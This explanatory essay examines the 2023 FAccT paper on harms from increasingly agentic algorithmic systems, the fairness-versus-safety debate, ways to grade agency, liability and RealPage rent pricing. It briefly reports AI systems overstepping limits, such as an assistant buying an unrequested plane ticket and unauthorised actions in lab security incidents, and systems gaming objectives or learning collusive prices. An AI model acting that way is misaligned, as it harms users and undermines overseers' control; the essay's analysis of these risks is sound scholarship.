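# "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023) as a link between AI fairness and AI safety research

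## The paper and the two research communities it connects

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* is a paper by Alan Chan, Rebecca Salganik, Alva Markelius and 19 coauthors, who presented it in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness. Chan and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems, which learn from data how to do a task instead of following rules written by a programmer, are gaining agency. In their sense, a system has more agency when it pursues goals over longer periods, with less instruction and with fewer people between its decisions and their effects. The term does not imply consciousness or moral responsibility. They expect harm to follow, and they want fairness researchers to start working on it before it does.

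Much of the existing worry about machines that pursue goals on their own had come from a different group, AI safety researchers. The two groups study overlapping problems, but they grew out of different disciplines and mostly publish in different places. Some of their best-known members quarrelled in public in the months before the conference.

### FATE and AI safety

Researchers in FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) study how algorithms affect people, especially marginalised groups, in areas such as health care, finance and policing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. FATE researchers call their approach sociotechnical, meaning that they study a technology together with the people, institutions and incentives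 around it.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru took up a typical FATE problem. They audited commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8%. A single accuracy figure for all faces would have hidden the gap. The audit appeared at the first meeting of the conference now called FAccT, which *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes as the field's central venue. FATE researchers also publish at AIES, a smaller conference on AI, ethics and society.

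AI safety is research on keeping capable AI systems from causing serious harm through misdirected goals, misuse or loss of human control. Roytburg and Miller trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people and thought human extinction was a real possibility. Effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources, has strongly influenced the field's direction. Many of its members treat preventing extinction as a moral priority.

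In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues turned part of this worry into an engineering agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their five problems is negative side effects. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot may knock the vase over because its objective gives the vase no value. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. Safety researchers have no single venue comparable to FAccT. They publish at large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, as well as in preprints and on web forums.

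The two fields tend to explain the same failure differently. Take a hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men. A safety researcher would probably look first for a mismatch between what the designer wanted and what the training rewarded. A FATE researcher would ask who chose the objective, whose past decisions are in the training data, and who answers to the rejected applicants. Roytburg and Miller describe this as the difference between a problem of control and a problem of justice. They also note that the fields need some similar tools. Both want to see inside opaque models, for instance, though FATE researchers want this mainly for the people a decision affects, and safety researchers mainly for those who must supervise the system.

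### Distraction and scope

Roytburg and Miller name two arguments that hold the communities apart. One, which they call the distraction argument, comes from the FATE side. It holds that talent, money and attention are finite, so devoting them to an improbable catastrophe takes them away from people whom existing systems already harm and delays justice for those people. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made this argument bluntly in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, August 2023). They listed present harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing.

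The most detailed reply comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the argument as claiming that talk of extinction has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and draws legislators' attention there too. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. Their example on legislation is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

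They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a laboratory worried about bias might focus on cleaning training data, which would do little against some of the dangers that concern safety researchers. Their case rests mostly on examples, which cannot show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI.

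There is better evidence about public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, showing people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate social harm or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout. This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but weak evidence about ministries and foundations, which do have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the matter as contested, with questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open.

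Some researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that the social and political damage done by existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If that is right, at least some work on present harms is also work on preventing catastrophe, although they present their account as a first step and do not estimate the size of the effect.

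The opposing argument, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that FATE researchers produce sound criticism of whole social systems but too little that anyone can build. For example, an engineer who is told that a model should be just or inclusive may not know what to change in its architecture or training.

FAccT's own record makes this hard to accept as a general description. Laufer and colleagues collected 224 papers from the conference's first four years, coded them by topic and surveyed people connected with the conference. They found an outsized focus on machine learning and quantitative work on fairness, which had displaced discussion of policy and governance. Critics inside the field complained that it was too mathematical. FATE researchers have also produced tools that engineers can use directly, including audits, datasheets that document datasets, and model cards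 that document models.

Still, the same survey gives the scoping argument some support. Respondents generally believed that the field's work had affected the world less than they had expected. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so they may not represent the field, but their answers suggest that defining fairness precisely is not enough to get people to use the definition.

### The quarrel of spring 2023

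These disagreements became front-page news with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which was dated 22 March 2023 and drew press coverage a week later. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research.

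More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it. One was Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute where several of Chan's coauthors worked. Mila announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The count on the letter's page later reached 31,810.

The letter combines the concerns of both fields, listing propaganda and the automation of jobs alongside the loss of control of civilisation. Its note on the risks of AI cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. The note's alphabetical list begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. That paper criticised the race to build ever larger language models and warned that fluent text encourages readers to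 imagine a mind behind it. It contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, who had helped to lead its work on AI ethics.

The four responded critically to the citation on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it, and calls on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In the passage that Axbom (2023) reposted the same day, they tied the Future of Life Institute to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They called it dangerous to be distracted by a fantasy of AI-made utopia or apocalypse. They also objected to language that "misattributes agency" to software,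 writing that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

The two sides were closer on regulation than their tone suggests. Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* that the four agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed them in 2021. But they rejected the letter's account of where the danger comes from. Mitchell said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, and that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege not everyone had. Roytburg and Miller later cited broad support for the moratorium as a sign of common ground between the fields, though the DAIR reply fits poorly with that reading.

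A second round followed on 30 May, when more than 350 researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told PopSci that the statement was self-serving hype (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*), and DAIR reposted its March reply.

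Some people did not take a side. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, joined Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind in signing another statement that year, this one on AI harms. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson cites a working group whose members held that both present harms and uncertain future hazards needed urgent attention.

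### Authors, funders and readers

Chan and his coauthors did not write their paper in response to any of this. They posted the first version as a preprint on 20 February 2023, about five weeks before the pause letter became news. They revised it on 12 May, and the final version is on pages 651 to 666 of the FAccT proceedings.

The 22 authors came from both fairness and safety research, and most worked at Mila, the University of Cambridge or the University of California, Berkeley. Four had ties to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a leading safety group. CHAI's notice of the paper (2023) lists Micah Carroll as a member and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Lauro Langosco and Yawen Duan as former interns. Langosco had studied how a system trained on a correct objective can still pursue a different one in a new environment. On the fairness side, Salganik had worked on fairness in recommender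 systems, and Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller had already published at FAccT on how organisations use explanations of their models' decisions.

The acknowledgements list funding for four people. Chan received support from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, and Duan from Longview Philanthropy. All three organisations have close links to effective altruism. Weller acknowledged a British government fellowship and the Leverhulme Trust, and Katherine Collins a Marshall Scholarship and the Cambridge Trust. These funding sources have no bearing on whether the arguments are good, but the DAIR statement had treated an organisation's longtermist connections as a reason for suspicion, and some FATE readers could have viewed this paper the same way.

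"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" explains what it means for an algorithmic system to become more agentic, drawing on ideas of agency from several disciplines. It argues that researchers need to anticipate the harms of such systems. It then discusses particular harms, including damage that builds up slowly across society and a community's loss of the power to govern itself, and some ways to prevent them.

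Chan and colleagues address all of this to FATE readers. The paper opens with the harms that FATE researchers have already documented and the work still needed to reduce them, so it would be unfair to say it ignores present harms. It then introduces ideas from AI safety through FATE's own literature. When Chan and colleagues suggest barring systems above some threshold of agency from sectors such as energy and health care, they cite as precedent a FATE campaign against using deep learning to predict criminality. When they discuss loss of human control, they start from FATE studies of power. They also respond directly to the charge about misattributed agency, stating that recognising agency in a system does not shift responsibility away from the humans behind it.

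"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" presents the research it proposes as a continuation of what FATE researchers already do, and it does not explicitly call for merging the two communities. A reader could take up nearly all of this research without accepting longtermism or having an opinion about human extinction.

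## Agency as four characteristics that come in degrees

Philosophers usually reserve the word "agency" for beings that act on beliefs and desires, whereas AI researchers call almost any program an agent if it takes in information and acts on it. Chan and colleagues describe four characteristics of algorithmic systems, and the more of these a system has, "particularly in combination", the more agency it has in their sense. They do not try to settle which use of the word is right or draw a line between agents and everything else.

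- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal that its operators or designers give it without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built or trained it to achieve one particular quantifiable objective.
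- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, to make predictions over a long horizon, or both.

The words "as if" mean that nobody has to establish whether the software wants anything. The philosopher Leonard Dung builds on this account in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. He explains the idea with a chess program, which has the goal of capturing the queen if assuming that it does helps an observer predict its moves.

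Chan and colleagues use the example of a literature review to illustrate an increase in agency. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows their references, takes notes and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic to search the literature online and compile the review itself. WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that could browse the web, could already do this to some extent.

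All four characteristics increase in this example. The user supplies a topic instead of a procedure, and nobody checks each paper before it goes into the document. The system's behaviour as a whole can be understood as an attempt to produce a review, whereas a search engine answers one query at a time. Its steps also depend on one another, since what it finds in one paper affects which paper it opens next. Chan and colleagues point out that the user would no longer need, or be able, to say which papers are relevant.

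Much of this comes from principal–agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as the owner of a company, gives a task to an agent, such as a manager. The manager acts on the owner's behalf (directness of impact), often over years (long-term planning), and the owner does not say how to do the job (underspecification). The two also have different incentives and information. For example, a manager who is paid per sale may make many sales to customers who soon want refunds, even if the manager is honest and competent. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent.

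The comparison explains why the paper focuses on agency. People who delegate a task lose some control over it, and they lose more the less they specify and check. The comparison fits software less well in other ways. A manager has interests before being hired and owes the owner legal duties, whereas a program has no such duties and its "incentives" come from its training.

### Autonomy, automated decisions, bugs and consciousness

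Autonomy is the closest concept to agency in this sense. Chan and colleagues take autonomy to mean the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, which corresponds mostly to directness of impact. They avoid the word because it combines characteristics they want to grade separately. For instance, a machine can run unattended for months while following instructions that specify every step.

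FATE researchers have long studied automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention. Chan and colleagues see their work as continuing this research with a different emphasis. Automated decision-making includes programs that apply explicit rules, such as one that refuses a benefit to anyone above an income limit, while they focus on systems that are given a task but not told how to do it, and on systems that act over long periods in open-ended environments. They say that FATE researchers had not concentrated on such systems because the systems had "not yet seen widespread public deployment". This is hard to reconcile with their own report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already put recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) into live products.

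"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" also distinguishes agency from bugs, which are mistakes such as a false assumption in a model or poor performance. A highly agentic system can cause harm without a bug, because it can do exactly what its training rewarded and still choose a method that no one would have approved.

Chan and colleagues leave consciousness aside entirely, which makes some apparent disagreements with philosophers less serious than they look. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within the rigid limits of objectives that someone else programmed. Chan and colleagues count a goal even if someone else set it. The two groups could therefore agree on everything a system does and still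 disagree about whether to call it an agent. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, describes a similar tension between how the two disciplines use the word.

### Problems with the definition

Chan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency using the example of factory robots, which they say "are autonomous but do not have agency". This is an odd claim if agency comes in degrees. A factory robot acts on the physical world without a human in between, so it scores high on at least one of the four characteristics and should have a little agency.

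Chan and colleagues justify their claim about the robot by saying that it works only inside the factory and affects only the product it is making. This concerns how far its effects spread, which none of the four characteristics measures. The claim could also be defended by reading "particularly in combination" to mean that the characteristics are multiplied, so that a system with a zero on any of them has no agency. But Chan and colleagues never propose this rule, and under it even a superb planner would have no agency if its every suggestion passed through a human.

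The definition of long-term planning is too broad. Because it counts predictions over a long horizon, a climate model that estimates temperatures in 2100 would seem to score very high, although it makes no decisions. Chan and colleagues do cite research showing that a system trained only to predict can learn to influence what it is predicting, for example by shifting users' interests. But this danger depends on whether the predictions reach the people they are about, and little on how far ahead the system predicts.

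Dung keeps the clause about predictions but also requires a planner to have learned that some steps are worth taking only because of what they make possible later, which excludes the climate model. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts the four characteristics but rewords this one as reasoning about a problem, constructing a plan and executing it step by step. This definition is better because it describes something a climate model does not do.

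Prediction also makes goal-directedness hard to judge. Dung thinks the best way to anticipate what a large language model will do is to treat it as having the goal of predicting text accurately. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a model that has learned only to imitate human text has no goals, and typically acquires them through later training on instructions and human feedback. Chan and colleagues' wording favours Dung's view, because accuracy at predicting the next word is a quantifiable objective. But a language model would then be strongly goal-directed before anyone had used it for a task, which they probably did not intend.

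A smaller problem is the word "underspecification". Chan and colleagues cite D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), who use it differently in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but may behave quite differently in use. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that starts the process, and found such differences in behaviour in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

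Underspecification in that sense means that the data do not determine which model the developer gets, and the developer may not know this. Chan and colleagues use the word to mean that an operator deliberately leaves the method open. A chess program that searches for moves using hand-written rules fits their sense because it has a goal and no prescribed moves, but it has no training process to be underspecified. The two ideas overlap in one respect, since a system that finds its own method of reaching a goal may find one that works in testing and fails afterwards.

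### Scoring three systems

The definition lists four characteristics that increase agency but gives no way to combine them into a total. For example, suppose someone scores three systems on each characteristic from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). The first is a welding robot that repeats a programmed path. The second is a recommender system that learns to keep people watching over several weeks. The third is a present-day coding agent that receives a feature request, spends hours editing files and running tests, and submits the result for a person to approve. The scores are made up for illustration.

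| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding robot | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommender system | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The coding agent gets only 2 for directness because a person approves its work, and only 2 for goal-directedness because "build this feature" is harder to quantify than viewing time.

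Under Dung's rule for comparing such profiles, system A has more agency than system B if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The recommender therefore has more agency than the robot. The rule can't rank the recommender against the coding agent, because each scores higher on two characteristics. More surprisingly, it can't rank the coding agent against the robot either, because the robot acts on the world more directly.

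Weighting the characteristics would settle these cases, but the result depends on the weights chosen. With equal weights, the recommender and the coding agent tie at 10 points and the robot has 4. Doubling the weight of directness puts the recommender ahead of the coding agent by 13 to 12, while doubling underspecification instead puts the coding agent ahead by the same score. The robot's rank is less sensitive to the weights, since directness would need more than seven times the weight of each other characteristic for the robot to overtake the coding agent.

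The same difficulty arises with published scores. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools, 3, 3, 4 and 3, and a Waymo self-driving car 4, 4, 4 and 2. The car scores higher on autonomy and efficacy, but the language model scores higher on generality. They also score ChatGPT-3.5 and the Go program AlphaGo, and Dung's rule leaves three of the six possible pairs among the four systems unranked.

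The lack of a total score for agency is not a problem for many purposes, and a regulator would learn more from a profile of the four characteristics than from a total. But a rule that bars systems above some threshold of agency, as Chan and colleagues suggest for certain sectors, would need either agreed weights for the characteristics or a separate limit for each.

### Responsibility for what an agent does

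Many FATE researchers object to the word "agency". If a company can say that its agent caused some harm, attention moves away from the people who designed, sold and deployed the system, and from the often badly paid workers whose labour it depends on. Chan and colleagues cite work that calls AI agency a myth for this reason. They share these concerns but defend using the word, arguing that people who think machines cannot have agency will not recognise when they are giving up their own.

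They support this by comparing algorithmic systems to employees. Employees are agents, and courts still hold employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so calling something an agent does not excuse whoever put it to work. The analogy successfully answers the claim that agency and human responsibility exclude each other.

The employee analogy is less reassuring about whether anyone will answer for the harm. Negligent hiring is an awkward example because the injured person generally has to show that the employer was careless, for instance by ignoring warning signs. A developer whose system found its own method can argue that nobody could have foreseen it. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that courts may struggle with such systems because existing rules rely on foreseeability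 and blame. Unlike software, an employee can also pay damages or go to prison.

An employee also usually has one employer, while an AI system may have several companies behind it. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let it spend money, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

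California has since made part of the reply into law. Under GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, so developers keep a better defence than the one the law removes.

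Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how ordinary people assign blame by asking British and American participants to judge stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had told the system to hack them, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average. When the user had asked only for money and the system chose the method, the user's average rating fell to 50, while the system's rose from 47 to 74.

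The user in the second story has also done much less wrong, so this result may not support the objection. Carro and Lagnado varied what the system did. They did not test whether the word "agent" changes people's judgement. In another experiment, they added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer about as causally important as the AI system that did the hacking, and lowered their ratings of the user. Handing a decision to a machine therefore seems to reduce the blame on its user more than on its maker, which should partly reassure critics who mainly worry that companies will escape blame.

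Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, points out that grading how much agency a system has leaves open what type of agency it has. The law already treats companies as agents that can own property and be sued, without settling whether a company has a conscience. A legislature could in principle do something similar for AI systems. Fourie considers this worth discussing because, in recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody had attributed the systems' unauthorised actions to either the companies or individual developers. Chan and colleagues insist that moral responsibility stays with humans, but a court would still have to decide which humans to hold responsible.

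### Later scales

Since 2023, researchers writing about agency have mostly kept the idea that it comes in degrees but changed the list of characteristics. They have kept underspecification the least, although Chan and colleagues used it to distinguish their work from research on automated decisions. Dung drops it and adds autonomy and the ability to act for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention underspecified objectives only at the highest level of goal complexity.

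Several of the newer scales partly measure ability. Shavit and colleagues grade "agenticness" by the complexity of a system's goals and environment, how well it adapts to the unexpected and how far it can work without supervision. A program that plays every board game expertly therefore scores higher than one that plays only chess. Counting the range of goals a system can achieve is hard to reconcile with their claim that agenticness is distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this difficulty by making generality a separate dimension.

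Their measure of efficacy also partly fixes the problem with factory robots. It combines how much a system can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. A system with limited powers in the physical world scores 3, the same as one with moderate powers that must act through people. The same model can therefore have different profiles in different deployments.

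Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a single scale with five levels, based on how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then decides how to call a function, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Margaret Mitchell had co-written the Stochastic Parrots paper and signed the reply that objected to misattributed agency. She and her coauthors doubt that software has agency in the philosophical sense and prefer the term "autonomy", though they cite Chan and colleagues on the need to anticipate the risks.

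An engineer can determine a system's level from its program, and any two systems can be ranked. But the level is a poor guide to consequences. A program that writes and runs code in a sealed test environment would be at the top, while a multi-step agent that controls a hospital's drug orders would be one level below. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents, which they also describe more narrowly as systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The narrower description excludes ordinary coding agents, which routinely write and run code within limits that people set.

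*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from ability. A developer can make a very capable model ask permission before each step, so its autonomy is a design decision. This suits FATE researchers' concerns, since they can ask who made the decision and why.

A list of agents, however, needs a cut-off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a later edition of the catalogue, includes only systems that meet all of its agency criteria, such as the ability to break a broad objective like "make money" into subgoals. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that there is still no standard definition. They use five dimensions of their own, including learning and the ability to stay consistent over time, and note that OpenAI's description of agents emphasises accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises a model's control over its own process.

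## Why the authors expected harm, and which harms they named

Chan and colleagues argue for studying agentic systems early because developers are building systems with more agency, companies are deploying them, and the pressures behind both trends will probably last. If they are right, researchers who wait for harm to appear before studying it will be too late to address some of it, because slow, widespread damage is hard to undo.

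### The forecast

The evidence about the development of agentic systems comes largely from games. Before 2013, reinforcement learning worked mainly in simple settings. Researchers then combined it with deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and the results improved quickly. Chan and colleagues cite DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, and Cicero, which reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The designers did not specify how to do either task. However, games have clear rules and scores, so success in them is weak evidence about performance on less clearly defined tasks.

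Increasingly agentic systems were already in use. Google had used reinforcement learning to control cooling in its data centres, and Amazon had applied it to its supply chain. Language models were also starting to act for their users. AutoGPT, for example, chained calls to GPT-4 to carry out broad tasks on a user's computer.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" gives five reasons to expect systems to keep becoming more agentic. The most important is profit. A more agentic system is cheaper because it needs less supervision, and it can search a wider range of solutions because nobody has prescribed one. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in one game confused people watching. The freedom to find such moves is commercially valuable, but it also allows a system to find harmful methods that nobody foresaw.

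Military rivalry is another pressure, since a country may fear an enemy whose systems don't wait for human decisions. Scientists and governments also want prestige. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, who expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people but said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Regulation was weak, and the European and British proposals of the time covered uses of AI rather than the development of agentic systems. Agency might also emerge without anyone intending it. For instance, adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved language models' multi-step reasoning, which is useful for long tasks.

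Chan and colleagues predicted that scaling up existing methods would make systems "appreciably more agentic". That forecast has held up well and now looks cautious. In 2023 AutoGPT was a novelty and ACT-1, a program meant to operate a computer from a single command, was still in development. By late 2026 developers were routinely giving coding agents jobs that take hours, and the latest AI Agent Index listed many agentic products. The accuracy of this forecast does not confirm the harms they expected, which need their own evidence.

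### Three objections

Chan and colleagues acknowledged that progress might be slow, because AI researchers had been overoptimistic before, benchmarks can be misleading, and the language models of the time were poor at planning. But they replied that their argument didn't depend on a breakthrough, because researchers had found predictable relationships between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it. Events since then have mostly supported them on this point.

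A harder objection is that companies might hesitate to deploy more agentic systems because deployed AI often does not work, as Raji and colleagues (2022) argued. Some systems break in unfamiliar conditions, and others have an impossible task, such as inferring criminality from someone's appearance. Chan and colleagues replied that hype and investment would outweigh companies' doubts, and pointed to repeated cycles of deployment and failure.

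This reply supports the forecast but weakens the link between agency and harm. A system that hurts people because it doesn't work has a bug, and the paper distinguishes bugs from agency. A FATE researcher could agree that agentic systems will spread and still expect ordinary failures, which the field already studies, to cause most of the harm.

The last objection is to techno-determinism, the belief that technology develops inevitably and decides what happens to society. Critics worry that it excuses developers and discourages regulation. Chan and colleagues replied that a person can campaign to ban a use of AI while also studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. That is a reasonable answer, and a government could at least change the incentives on which the forecast is based. But they also wrote that technical barriers would be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy",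 which is close to the determinism the critics object to.

### Rent-setting software

Chan and colleagues first list harms that are systemic (pervasive in society) and delayed (appearing some time after their cause). Such harms can build up from decisions that each look trivial. Their example is software that recommends rents to landlords. They cite a 2022 investigation in which Vogell and colleagues suggested that a single algorithm might have significantly raised rents across the United States.

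The algorithm belonged to RealPage, a Texas company. Its software uses rent data from many landlords to estimate how many tenants a building would lose at a higher price, and then recommends a rent. A landlord who raises the rent loses some tenants to the building next door. But if both buildings use the same software and it maximises their joint profit, it doesn't count those tenants as losses.

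A seller's most profitable markup, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the percentage of customers lost when the price rises by 1%. If one building loses 5% of its tenants when it alone raises rent by 1%, its most profitable markup is 20% of the rent. If every building using the software raises rent by 1% and the group loses only 4% of its tenants, the most profitable markup is 25%.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 to find out which kind of pricing landlords were doing. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used pricing software charged less than comparable landlords and filled more apartments, so the software was partly helping them respond to the market. But where more neighbouring buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and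 had more empty apartments, which better responsiveness alone cannot explain.

They then built a model of renters' choices in ten cities. They found that joint profit maximisation among users of the same program fitted the data better than individual profit maximisation, but found no significant sign of coordination between users of RealPage's program and users of its main rival's. They estimate that coordination among users of the same program added $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million apartments.

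The size of the effect is uncertain. In slides from the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) put it at $53. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), which also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, estimated $70 a month and more than $3.8 billion for 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The cause is also uncertain, because sharing information can change prices even when nobody colludes, as Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).

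The courts have not resolved the question. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it had helped competing landlords align their rents. The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). Renters in a separate class action won settlements of nearly $360 million, which a Tennessee court approved in October 2026 (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The defendants in those settlements deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

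Illinois and eight other states are still suing RealPage after a court refused to dismiss their claims, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Washington, D.C.'s case also continues, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

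If the estimates are right, this is a systemic harm, but it is a poor example of harm from agency because the software gives advice that a human can reject. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a report that managers accept 80 to 90% of its recommendations, while RealPage puts the figure below 50% (Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*). The Justice Department also alleged that RealPage encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically and had advisers monitor whether they complied. That would make the software's impact more direct than its advisory role suggests.

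Still, a human consultant with the same confidential data and clients could have done much the same damage. The Justice Department's settlement terms fit this explanation because they restrict information and coordination. RealPage must stop using competitors' current private data to set rents, train its models only on data at least 12 months old, and remove or redesign features that limit price cuts or align competitors' prices. The terms would allow a highly agentic program that priced each building independently.

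Pricing programs that do not pool data are better evidence for the paper's thesis. Calder-Wang and Kim describe simulations in which separate reinforcement-learning programs reach collusive prices. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms where two stations competed, but not where a station had no competitor. If programs can learn to avoid competing without being told to, their freedom to choose a method partly explains the higher prices.

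### Recommender systems

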